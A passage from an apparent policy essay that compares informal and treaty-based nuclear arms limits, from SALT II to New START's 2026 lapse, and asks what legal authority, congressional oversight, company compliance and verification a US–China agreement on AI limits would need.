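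The Iran deal ended despite accurate monitoring and good compliance reports, because cheating was not Trump's main complaint. SALT II, by contrast, ended partly over violations that Moscow would not reverse.

### New START's limits from 2023 to 2026

New START was a ratified treaty, which Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) describes it as the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for the five years its text allowed.

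The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they had still not resumed when Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies wanted to see it defeated in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and withheld its own data in response. Both governments kept to the limits for the next three years, though the United States considered them legally binding and Russia considered them voluntary.

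In the last figures the two countries exchanged, for 1 September 2022, Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, and 1,549 warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The United States declared 659 missiles and bombers and 1,420 warheads. Because satellites cannot count warheads, the uncertainty was about the limit Russia had almost reached.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it "by a small number". The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that it threatened American security. Without data and inspections, the department had lost its baseline for judging the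 warhead count, though it conceded that even with them some uncertainty would have remained. When it raised the issue in December 2024, Russia repeated its promise to stay within the limits and declined to discuss the matter.

This is a reasonable result for a promise without verification. National technical means could rule out a big violation but could not settle whether there was a small one, and a government that wanted to distrust Russia could use that doubt. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department had earlier judged that Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, so confidence fell over two years although no one had found a clear breach.

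#### The offer and the American answer

With New START about to expire, Putin offered on 22 September 2025 to keep its central limits for one more year, provided the United States "acts in a similar spirit". The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the US government never answered formally, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

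Accounts conflict over what the two governments privately agreed that week. Axios reported that their negotiators, meeting in Abu Dhabi, had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described this as a reported handshake deal "not to do anything drastic" while talks went on. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had approved such an arrangement. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that the negotiators had discussed arms control, but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Associated Press report *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (Isachenkov, 2026). On 17 February the US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, denied that any such agreement existed. "We are no longer bound by New START treaty limits,"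 Yeaw said, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

Between these two denials, on 11 February, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and added that the United States seemed in no hurry to do so. This closely resembles Reagan's no-undercut pledge with the roles reversed, except that the Soviet government answered Reagan in 1982 with a promise of its own, while the United States made none in 2026. Moscow therefore has only American behavior to go by.

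The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Washington research group that favors stronger nuclear forces, defended the refusal. It argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 and that the United States would have been binding itself alone while facing two nuclear rivals, Russia and China. The argument about China is the stronger of the two. Putin's offer depended on reciprocity, so the United States could have dropped the limits as soon as it had evidence of Russian cheating. But a limit that suits two countries becomes less attractive to one of them when a third is building quickly, even if the other complies. This problem did not arise under SALT II because China's arsenal was then very small.

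#### What the forces did

The public evidence suggests that both countries have stayed near the old limits, though neither has declared its numbers under the treaty since 2023. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February. That figure is above the treaty limit only because it includes bombs in Europe and several weapons for each heavy bomber, which the treaty counted as one warhead. About 1,370 of the warheads were on ballistic missiles. Adding one for each of the 43 bombers in the last American declaration gives about 1,410, well below the limit. In November, *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) still placed both countries below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but had to rely on the exchanged totals from 2022.

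Either country could change this quickly. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia might initially add warheads faster than the United States. The same fear of a faster rival helped sustain the SALT limits in 1985.

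The United States may also soon exceed one of the limits. To comply with New START, it had closed four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen tubes, with work that could begin after 1 March 2026. In its last exchange of data, the United States was exactly at the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers. Unless the Navy or Air Force retired another launcher or bomber, reopening even one tube would break that ceiling, much as the 131st B-52 broke a SALT II limit in 1986. Reopening all 56 would take months or years.

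A planned change in US nuclear strategy, however, could make the old limits easier to accept. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes Pentagon plans to rely more on tactical weapons and put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Destroying those forces is a major argument for a larger strategic arsenal.

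#### Where matters stand in December 2026

The six months in the reported handshake ran out in August with no sign of negotiations. A source told the Russian business daily Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering more initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Two weeks later, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov complained that Washington reserved the right to exceed the limits at any time (Lenta.ru, *В МИД высказались о продолжении переговоров с США по ДСНВ*, 2026). He did not accuse the United States of having exceeded them.

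On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no numerical limits. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Ryabkov saw no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China. Lewis proposed that the three presidents each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with no inspections or cuts. Russia's conditional promise still stands, and Washington has not formally answered it.

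By December 2026 Russia's voluntary restraint had lasted three years and nine months, the last ten months without a treaty in force. So far the limits have held about as well as the SALT ceilings did in their early years, when neither side had much reason to exceed them. The restraint has not yet been tested by the need to retire a useful weapon to stay within the limits, which is when restraint under SALT II ended.

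### What a binding treaty adds

Legal force does not prevent exit either, as the United States has left two ratified treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush wanted to build a defense that the treaty prohibited, so he gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

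Each treaty lasted about 30 years and ended for reasons similar to those in the SALT II record. In one case, a planned weapon system conflicted with the limit, and in the other, the two sides could not resolve a complaint about a deployed missile. Both times, a US president withdrew without a vote in Congress. These cases therefore make it hard to test whether restraint lasts longer when ending it takes several people's consent, because on the American side one leader could end every commitment in this group, ratified or not.

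Legally binding treaties had other advantages. The INF Treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles, verified by inspectors, a far more demanding reduction than anything the United States and the Soviet Union did under SALT II. It also required notice before withdrawal, which gave allies time to respond and Russia time to reconsider. By contrast, the Soviet Union gave almost no notice before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961, ending an informal moratorium.

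Access for inspectors may be the most important difference. When START, New START's predecessor, was about to expire in late 2009, the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the treaty's limits. Lewis writes that Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could allow foreign inspectors in. In June 2010, before the Senate approved New START, General Kevin Chilton, who commanded U.S. nuclear forces, warned Congress that without the treaty the United States would have "no insight" into what Russia was doing.

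A non-binding agreement can be verified more strictly than a binding one. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 was legally binding but, as Liang and Kimball note, contained no new verification provisions. The Iran nuclear deal was not legally binding, yet it had some of the most intrusive inspections of any arms agreement. Those inspections were possible because the IAEA already had legal authority under a separate safeguards agreement, and Iran agreed to apply a stricter protocol provisionally. A political agreement can therefore use inspectors who already have authority under a binding one.

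### Why governments choose informality

Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) explains why governments sometimes choose informal agreements over treaties. No court can force a major power to keep either kind, so a treaty's main advantage is that it puts a government's reputation at stake more visibly. Governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid that exposure, avoid ratification, keep the freedom to revise the terms, or reach a deal fast. These features make an informal promise easier to obtain, but also a weaker signal that the government will keep it.

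Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) treats legal force as a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly an agreement obliges its members, how precise its rules are and how much authority it gives outsiders to interpret and apply them. Harder law makes promises more credible, but it is harder to negotiate and leaves governments less freedom. Softer law suits governments that are unsure how an agreement will work out. The Iran deal was soft on obligation but hard on precision, and it delegated some authority to the IAEA. The pledge on hacking was soft on all three.

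Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) adds that these choices affect each other. Raustiala separates an agreement's legal form from its depth (how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway) and its structure (its arrangements for monitoring and penalties). Governments that insist on legal force may accept weaker content or monitoring to get it. The 2002 treaty, which was binding but added no new verification measures, fits this well.

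If governments choose between binding and non-binding agreements according to what they are promising, comparing how long the two kinds last will not show the effect of legal force. The ABM and INF treaties lasted about ten times as long as the test moratorium and the Iran deal. But both treaties had enough support at the start for a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Iran deal did not, which is partly why Obama made it a political commitment. Even if it had been legally binding, it might have been just as short-lived, because the president who ended it came from the same opposition that prevented ratification.

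Selection can also raise the survival rate of informal promises. Governments may leave a promise informal because it requires little of them, as with the 1991 promises on tactical nuclear weapons, and it then survives without having restrained anyone. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about treaties in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that high compliance often means the agreement required little. The survival rate could therefore understate or overstate the next promise's chances, depending on why the governments making it avoided a treaty.

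A fairer test is to follow one promise while its legal form changes. SALT I's Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty became binding in 1990, and New START lapsed in 2026. There is no evidence that the weapons programs changed suddenly in any of these cases. Monitoring did change. Ratifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty brought better measurement of nuclear tests, while New START's data exchanges and inspections had stopped before the treaty lapsed. Three cases are few, and ten months is a short time to judge the effects of New START's lapse. Still, the cases suggest that legal form affects how well governments can check each other more than whether they keep a convenient limit.

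Of the conditions drawn from SALT II, leaving room for existing plans fits these cases best. All three limits that lasted or are still holding did this, and the moratorium and the Iran deal did not. The preference for standstills needs qualifying, because governments did make cuts when they no longer wanted the weapons or received something valuable in return. Rough equality explains little about which limits lasted, and the moratorium and the Iran deal failed despite support from allies or negotiators. In the table, "complaints" means whether the accused side could have satisfied the main complaint.

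| | Test moratorium | Threshold Test Ban | Nuclear initiatives | Hacking pledge | Iran deal | New START limits since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for existing plans | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, so far |
| Standstill or cut | Complete stop | Standstill | Deep cuts | Complete stop | Cuts, then standstill | Standstill |
| Complaints | Partly | Yes | Yes, but with no way to prove it | Yes, but with no way to prove it | No | Partly; China is outside the limits |
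| Allies or talks needed it | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No active talks |
| Rough equality | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| How long it held | 34 months | Over 14 years, then binding | Cuts largely kept; Russian compliance disputed | 2–3 years at most | Under 28 months; Iran over 41 | 3 years 9 months, still holding as far as is known |

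## What leaders can promise and deliver without the legislature

The legal form of a promise determines whose consent a leader needs and whose conduct the leader can control. Control matters more for artificial intelligence than it did for SALT II in 1979. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev promised to limit weapons that their own armed forces held, whereas a president who promised to limit AI would mostly be making a promise about private companies.

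### Four ways to commit the United States

A US president can make a promise to another government by any of these routes:

| Route | Who must consent | What binds a later president | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | A duty under international law, and sometimes domestic law too | On the treaty's own terms, usually after notice; presidents have withdrawn without a vote |
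| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in both houses | The same international duty, plus any statute that carries out the agreement | The president can probably withdraw, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president alone, on subjects within the president's constitutional powers | A duty under international law | A later president can withdraw on the agreement's terms |
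| Politically binding commitment | The president alone, on almost any subject | Nothing in law | Either government can stop at any time |

A treaty constrains a later president less than its legal force suggests, as the American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties showed. A statute is harder to undo because both houses of Congress must vote to repeal it. A politically binding commitment backed by a statute can therefore be more durable than a treaty without one. The Kimberley Process, an international scheme to stop the trade in diamonds that finance wars, is not legally binding between governments, but Congress wrote it into American law in the Clean Diamond Trade Act, as Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) note in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*.

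An executive agreement made on the president's own authority is the least certain route. According to Bradley and colleagues, most commentators think this authority covers only a few matters, such as recognizing a foreign government or settling claims against one. The executive branch takes a broader view. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine for which the State Department cited only the president's powers as commander-in-chief and in foreign relations. Courts have said little about the limits of these powers. A president could try to make a binding agreement on military AI this way, but a rival country would have reason to doubt that it would survive a challenge at home.

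Politically binding commitments raise fewer doubts of this kind, since few people dispute the president's power to make them. They have also grown in importance as treaties have become rarer. When members of Congress asked in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in the first three and a half years of his first term, and Joe Biden sent three in two years. Executive agreements fell too, from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Bradley and colleagues, who call politically binding commitments "nonbinding agreements", sent information requests to more than twenty agencies and collected over three thousand such joint statements and formal agreements. Their count does not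 measure how well the United States keeps these promises.

These promises can outlast the presidents who make them. As secretary of war, William Howard Taft defended an arrangement over cities at the ends of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will", and later administrations continued to observe it. Reagan also continued to observe Carter's promise on SALT II. But successors are not obliged to keep such promises. Secretary of State Robert Lansing said his 1917 agreement with Japan about China stood only as long as the president and the State Department wanted to continue the policy.

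Governments do not always agree on whether an agreement between them is legally binding. The United States treated the Iran deal as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In 2019 the United States called a migration agreement with Mexico binding, but Mexico did not. There is no universally accepted test for settling such disputes, so governments can avoid a later argument by stating the agreement's legal status in the text.

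### What a signature alone requires

When Carter signed SALT II, he took on a limited duty set out in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work. A signatory must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of a treaty until it ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, but according to *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley 2007), the State Department has described the Article 18 rule as customary international law, which binds countries that have not joined the convention.

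Lawyers disagree about how much the duty covers. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued that a treaty's core obligations apply from signature. Bradley, relying on the drafting history, thinks a signatory must avoid only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with or benefit from the treaty after ratification. On Bradley's reading, Article 18 probably never required either side to stay under the SALT II ceilings, because a government that built too many launchers in 1980 could still have dismantled them once the treaty took effect.

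The legal duty created by signing SALT II lasted three years at most. In 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "we consider SALT II dead and have so informed the Soviets", and NTI dates the American announcement to 1981. The United States stayed within the MIRV limits for more than four years after the duty ended. Reagan's officials took care not to revive it. In April 1986 the White House (1986) explained that Reagan had dismantled a Poseidon submarine the year before "not to comply or abide by an unratified, expired treaty" but to give the Soviet Union time to show restraint of its own.

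A president who wants the country to stay bound by an unratified treaty can cite Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. After the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, Clinton maintained that the American signature still barred the country from testing. Senator Trent Lott replied that the vote had released it from that obligation.

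With AI, the duty under Article 18 would matter most for acts that nobody can undo. Suppose two governments signed a treaty to keep the most capable models out of general circulation. If one of them published such a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) before ratification, it would arguably defeat the treaty's purpose, because no one could take the copies back. It would be harder to argue that Article 18 forbade training a model slightly larger than the treaty allowed.

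### A statute on limiting armaments

Congress anticipated that a president might try to limit American weapons without its consent. A 1961 provision, now *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, forbids the executive branch, when acting under any statute, to "obligate the United States to reduce or limit" its armed forces or armaments by a militarily significant amount. The exceptions are a treaty made with the Senate's consent and "further affirmative legislation by the Congress". Congress used the second in 1972, when it approved the SALT I Interim Agreement by joint resolution.

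Whether a politically binding commitment falls under the ban depends mainly on the word "obligate". A president's lawyers would say that a promise without legal force does not obligate the United States to do anything. Past practice supports that reading. The 1977 statement on SALT I, Reagan's no-undercut pledge and George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 all limited American arms, and no president sought approval for any of them. The lawyers could add that the ban covers only actions under an act of Congress, and that a president making a political promise relies directly on the Constitution.

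The contrary argument is that Congress wanted control over real reductions, and that a promise which leads the Navy to scrap submarines reduces armaments just as a treaty does. This is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but the text gives it weak support. Congress also passed up the chance to defend this reading in 1986, when most of the House wanted Reagan to keep the unratified limits and he wanted to abandon them.

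An AI commitment also raises the question of what counts as an armament. A promise not to field a type of autonomous weapon clearly concerns armaments. A ceiling on the training compute of private companies does not appear to, though an opponent could argue that it does if the Pentagon planned to use the models. The provision is therefore a small obstacle to a non-binding promise about commercial models, but a serious one to a legally binding limit on military AI that a president made alone.

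### What Congress must be told

Until 2023 a president could usually make a politically binding commitment without informing Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 covered only legally binding executive agreements. Congress extended it in December 2022, with effect from September 2023. Each month the secretary of state must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument", along with the legal authority for it. The State Department must also publish most of these texts at least every 120 days.

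An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee used this power to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary of state supplied it.

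A US–China commitment on AI would almost certainly be significant enough to fall under the act's reporting requirement, but it could still be left out. The act exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a pledge between two defense ministries about military AI might go unreported. The State Department did report a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, but that was because the understanding was made under the president's own powers. A spoken promise between two leaders might also go unreported. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act requires officials to put oral binding agreements in writing but doesn't require this for non-binding ones.

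The State Department has also been slow to comply. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations, some about late and incomplete reports. The publisher of *Lawfare*, a website on national security law, sued over missing and late publications, and on 31 August a federal court let most of the lawsuit go ahead.

Reporting lets opponents attack the text and supporters fund its commitments or turn them into a statute, though it gives Congress no veto. A rival government can also learn from the published notices how little legal authority supports an American promise. For every non-binding instrument reported through July 2026, including a memorandum of understanding with Iran signed that June, the State Department cited only the president's authority over foreign affairs.

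### How Congress fought for the SALT II limits

Congress can also try to hold a president to a promise that it never approved. Three weeks after Reagan announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, the House voted 256 to 145 for a resolution urging him to keep to the numerical sublimits as long as the Soviet Union did. The count comes from Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986) opposed the resolution and noted that it would lack the force of law.

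A ban on spending does have that force, and in August the House turned to the defense budget. Norman Dicks, a Democrat, proposed to deny money for weapons that broke the SALT II limits. William Broomfield, a Republican, offered a ban that would apply only when the Soviet Union complied with every provision of the treaty. Because the administration said the Soviets were violating several provisions, Broomfield's version would have restrained nothing. The House rejected it by 214 votes to 199, according to Voteview. It adopted the Dicks amendment and then refused, by 247 to 163 in Voteview's count, to remove it along with several other arms control measures. Speakes (1986), in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the House of Representatives*, complained that the bill would undercut "delicate and sensitive" negotiations.

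Democratic leaders then dropped the arms control provisions so that Reagan could negotiate freely with Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland that October, and felt betrayed when he exceeded the SALT II limit in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Press for Arms Pacts*, this resentment helped produce a new attempt in 1987, when the House voted 208 to 178 for an emergency spending bill that ordered Reagan back under the treaty's limits. On 6 May it voted 245 to 181, according to Voteview, to add another ban to the next defense bill. That ban would lapse if the president could verify that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limits.

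Before 1 October 1987, the Senate had never backed anything stronger than a non-binding resolution. That day it voted 55 to 44 against setting aside Senator Dale Bumpers's binding amendment on SALT II compliance. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987) reported that eight Republicans sided with Bumpers and seven Democrats opposed him. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, warned that the measure would slow progress toward a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed that treaty in December, so the pressure from Congress did not visibly harm the talks.

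In November the White House and Congress agreed on a one-year compromise that dropped the binding language, as the Los Angeles Times describes in *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*. The Navy would retire the Poseidon submarine Andrew Jackson and its 16 launchers, while the Air Force could convert up to 19 more B-52 bombers to carry cruise missiles. The United States was already 23 over the ceiling of 1,320, so these changes would leave it at most 26 over at the end of the year. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the administration would stop its buildup of launchers, although "nothing in the law will order it explicitly to endorse SALT." When Reagan signed the bill, the White House (1987) welcomed the fact that Congress had deleted or changed the provisions it had objected to.

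Congress thus restored a rough freeze slightly above the treaty's level, but the amount by which the United States exceeded that level had more than doubled by the end of 1989. The majorities in Congress also came too late to prevent the breach, because members had given up their best chance in October 1986 for only goodwill in return.

Congress had leverage because the government was paying for the bombers. It would have the same leverage over an AI system that the Pentagon wanted to buy, but it has no money to withhold from a company that pays for its own training runs.

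### What a Chinese leader's promise means

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties divides agreements by importance. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify political treaties, border treaties and treaties that conflict with Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many lesser agreements, and ministries only have to file routine ones. A promise that neither side intends as an agreement under international law needs none of these steps.

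The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee, which is very unlikely to refuse a treaty the leadership wants. Chinese ratification therefore adds little evidence of commitment beyond the leadership's own decision, whereas a two-thirds vote in the US Senate shows support from the president's opponents. China also has experience with unratified restraint. It signed the test ban treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it, but says it has observed a moratorium on nuclear tests since that year.

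Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012 and faces no term limit as president, so a promise from Xi is less exposed to a change of leader than an American one. But the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking broke down even though Xi remained in power. Foreign governments also find it hard to learn whether Chinese officials have been ordered to carry out a promise, because Chinese decisions mostly lack the public record of hearings, roll calls and lawsuits that American ones leave. A negotiator could ask Beijing for a domestic step that outsiders can see, such as a published regulation that names the ministry responsible.

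### Making companies comply

Reagan was able to have the submarine Sam Rayburn dismantled in 1985 because the government owned it and the Navy followed his orders. A president has similar control over how the armed forces use AI. But private companies own most frontier AI, and a politically binding commitment is not domestic law, nor, according to Bradley and colleagues, has anyone ever seriously suggested that it is.

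Two Supreme Court cases show how far a president can act without new legislation. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. In 1981 it upheld an agreement with Iran that freed American hostages and suspended private lawsuits against Iran, because Congress had authorized part of what the president did and had long accepted similar settlements. A president who wanted to make companies comply with an international promise about AI would therefore need a statute to rely on, and the existing ones were written for other purposes.

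**Export controls.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to send chips, software or technical data abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Export controls suit an international bargain because a president can loosen or tighten them largely without Congress. But they do not stop an American company from training and using a model of any size in the United States, and they generally do not cover weights that a developer has published.

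The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to require companies to fill defense orders before others and to demand information from industry. In October 2023 Biden used the act to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new order like it would help the government check whether companies were keeping within an agreed limit. Using the act to forbid a training run would be much harder to defend in court, since its purpose is to secure production for national defense. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

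The government can refuse to buy from developers that exceed an agreed limit. This might persuade a company that values federal contracts to comply, but a company with enough private customers could give up those contracts and exceed the limit anyway.

After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use the act to cut foreign customers off from American data centers. It probably wouldn't reach an American company training a model in the United States with its own money, although foreign investment in the company might give the government an argument for applying it. The Supreme Court is not inclined to read the act broadly. In February 2026 it ruled that the act does not authorize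 tariffs.

LawAI, a legal research group, calls it a serious problem that the government relies on powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and gives the affected company no due process. This also matters to foreign governments, because if a company can ask a judge to suspend the order that carries out an American promise, the promise may fail even though the president wants to keep it.

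A president could instead ask companies to cooperate, as Biden did in July 2023, when seven developers made voluntary commitments on safety testing and security. This is quick and needs no statute, but a promise between governments that has no legal force would then depend on company promises that also have none, and each company could gain by leaving first.

#### China's equivalents

Chinese officials have more ways to direct companies, and companies are less able to stop them in court. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The Communist Party has committees inside large private firms, and the state influences these firms' access to finance, land and computing power.

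China's published AI rules are narrower than this power would allow. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must meet content and data rules, and services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to models that a developer keeps for research or internal use, which a limit on training would most need to cover. China could issue a new rule or simply instruct its few leading developers. Controlling overseas subsidiaries, small laboratories backed by local governments, and models whose weights are already online would be harder.

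These differences affect which promises each side could carry out under its present laws:

| Promise | US president, without new legislation | Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how the armed forces use AI | Yes, by order | Yes, by order |
| Restrict exports of chips and unpublished weights | Yes, for as long as the controls stay in force | Yes |
| Learn about large training runs | Probably, through a reporting rule like that of 2023 | Yes |
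| Cap companies' training compute | Only if the companies cooperate or the courts accept a stretched reading of an old law | Probably |
| Stop open release of the strongest models | Doubtful, partly because a ban could violate free speech | Probably for new models; older ones cannot be recalled |

### What new laws would add

American states have regulated frontier AI ahead of Congress. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes the main duties in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual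 independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make companies describe their risks but do not limit how much they train. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern in state bills and foreign rules, which repeatedly call for safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. The lawmakers behind the three state laws evidently think more is necessary, since they urged the leading laboratories in a September 2026 letter to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The state laws would still help an international commitment, because incident reports and audits would give both governments evidence they now lack about American companies.

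Bills in Congress would go further on oversight. The FRONTIER Act, as the Foundation for American Innovation describes it, would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside organization with access to their full operations and records. Every six months, the organization would send an assessment to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The requirement would apply only to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years, so a smaller company that trained a very capable model might be exempt.

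The most detailed proposals for letting the government block AI models have come from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing to replace the weaker approach in Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework would let the government block or delay deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

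That framework dealt with deployment. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government should also be able to block risky training. The outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules in their own favor. Amodei does have a commercial interest, which is a reason to examine the thresholds and exemptions, but it doesn't justify rejecting a power to stop training.

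A president now most lacks the power to restrict AI training. With it, the government could keep a promise to Beijing to hold training below an agreed level, though regulators would need authority to act on an international commitment as well as on the danger of a particular model. Congress could also make the restriction conditional, as the House did in its 1987 amendment on SALT II, so that it would lapse if the president could verify that China had exceeded the limit.

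## Choosing AI limits that a rival can check

An American president with the legal power to cap AI training would still need to know whether China was keeping to the same cap, and China's leaders would want to know whether American companies were. The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with most of SALT II without sending inspectors to each other's bases, because they had chosen to limit weapons that satellites could see. Few of the things governments might limit in AI are as visible.

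### How satellites checked SALT II

Missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers were large, numbered a few thousand and took years to build. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University described how the United States watched them in *SALT II: Verification*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in June 1979. The newest American satellites could pick out objects about a foot across from 100 miles up. Infrared sensors worked at night and through camouflage, and radar worked through cloud. Analysts could spot new silos under construction and count submarines in the shipyards.

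Milburn and Watman also argued that each side had many chances to notice the other's new weapons. A weapon had to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, which took at least ten years, and the United States could hope to observe every stage after the first. Even if each of those four stages had a 50 percent chance of escaping notice, all four would escape only about 6 percent of the time. That figure is probably too low because it assumes the four chances are independent, and a government that can hide a factory can probably hide a test too. Still, a program that takes ten years leaves the other side time to respond even if it misses the early stages.

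The treaty made the satellites' job easier. The rule that counted every launcher of a tested type as MIRVed was one example, and *SALT II Text* (1979) contains several more:

- Any new or converted launcher for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the outside from a launcher for other missiles.
- An aircraft of a heavy bomber type escaped the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features which showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft in this way.
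- Neither side could build shelters over its silos that blocked the view from above.
- The two governments were to keep a shared record of their forces in ten categories and update it at regular meetings.

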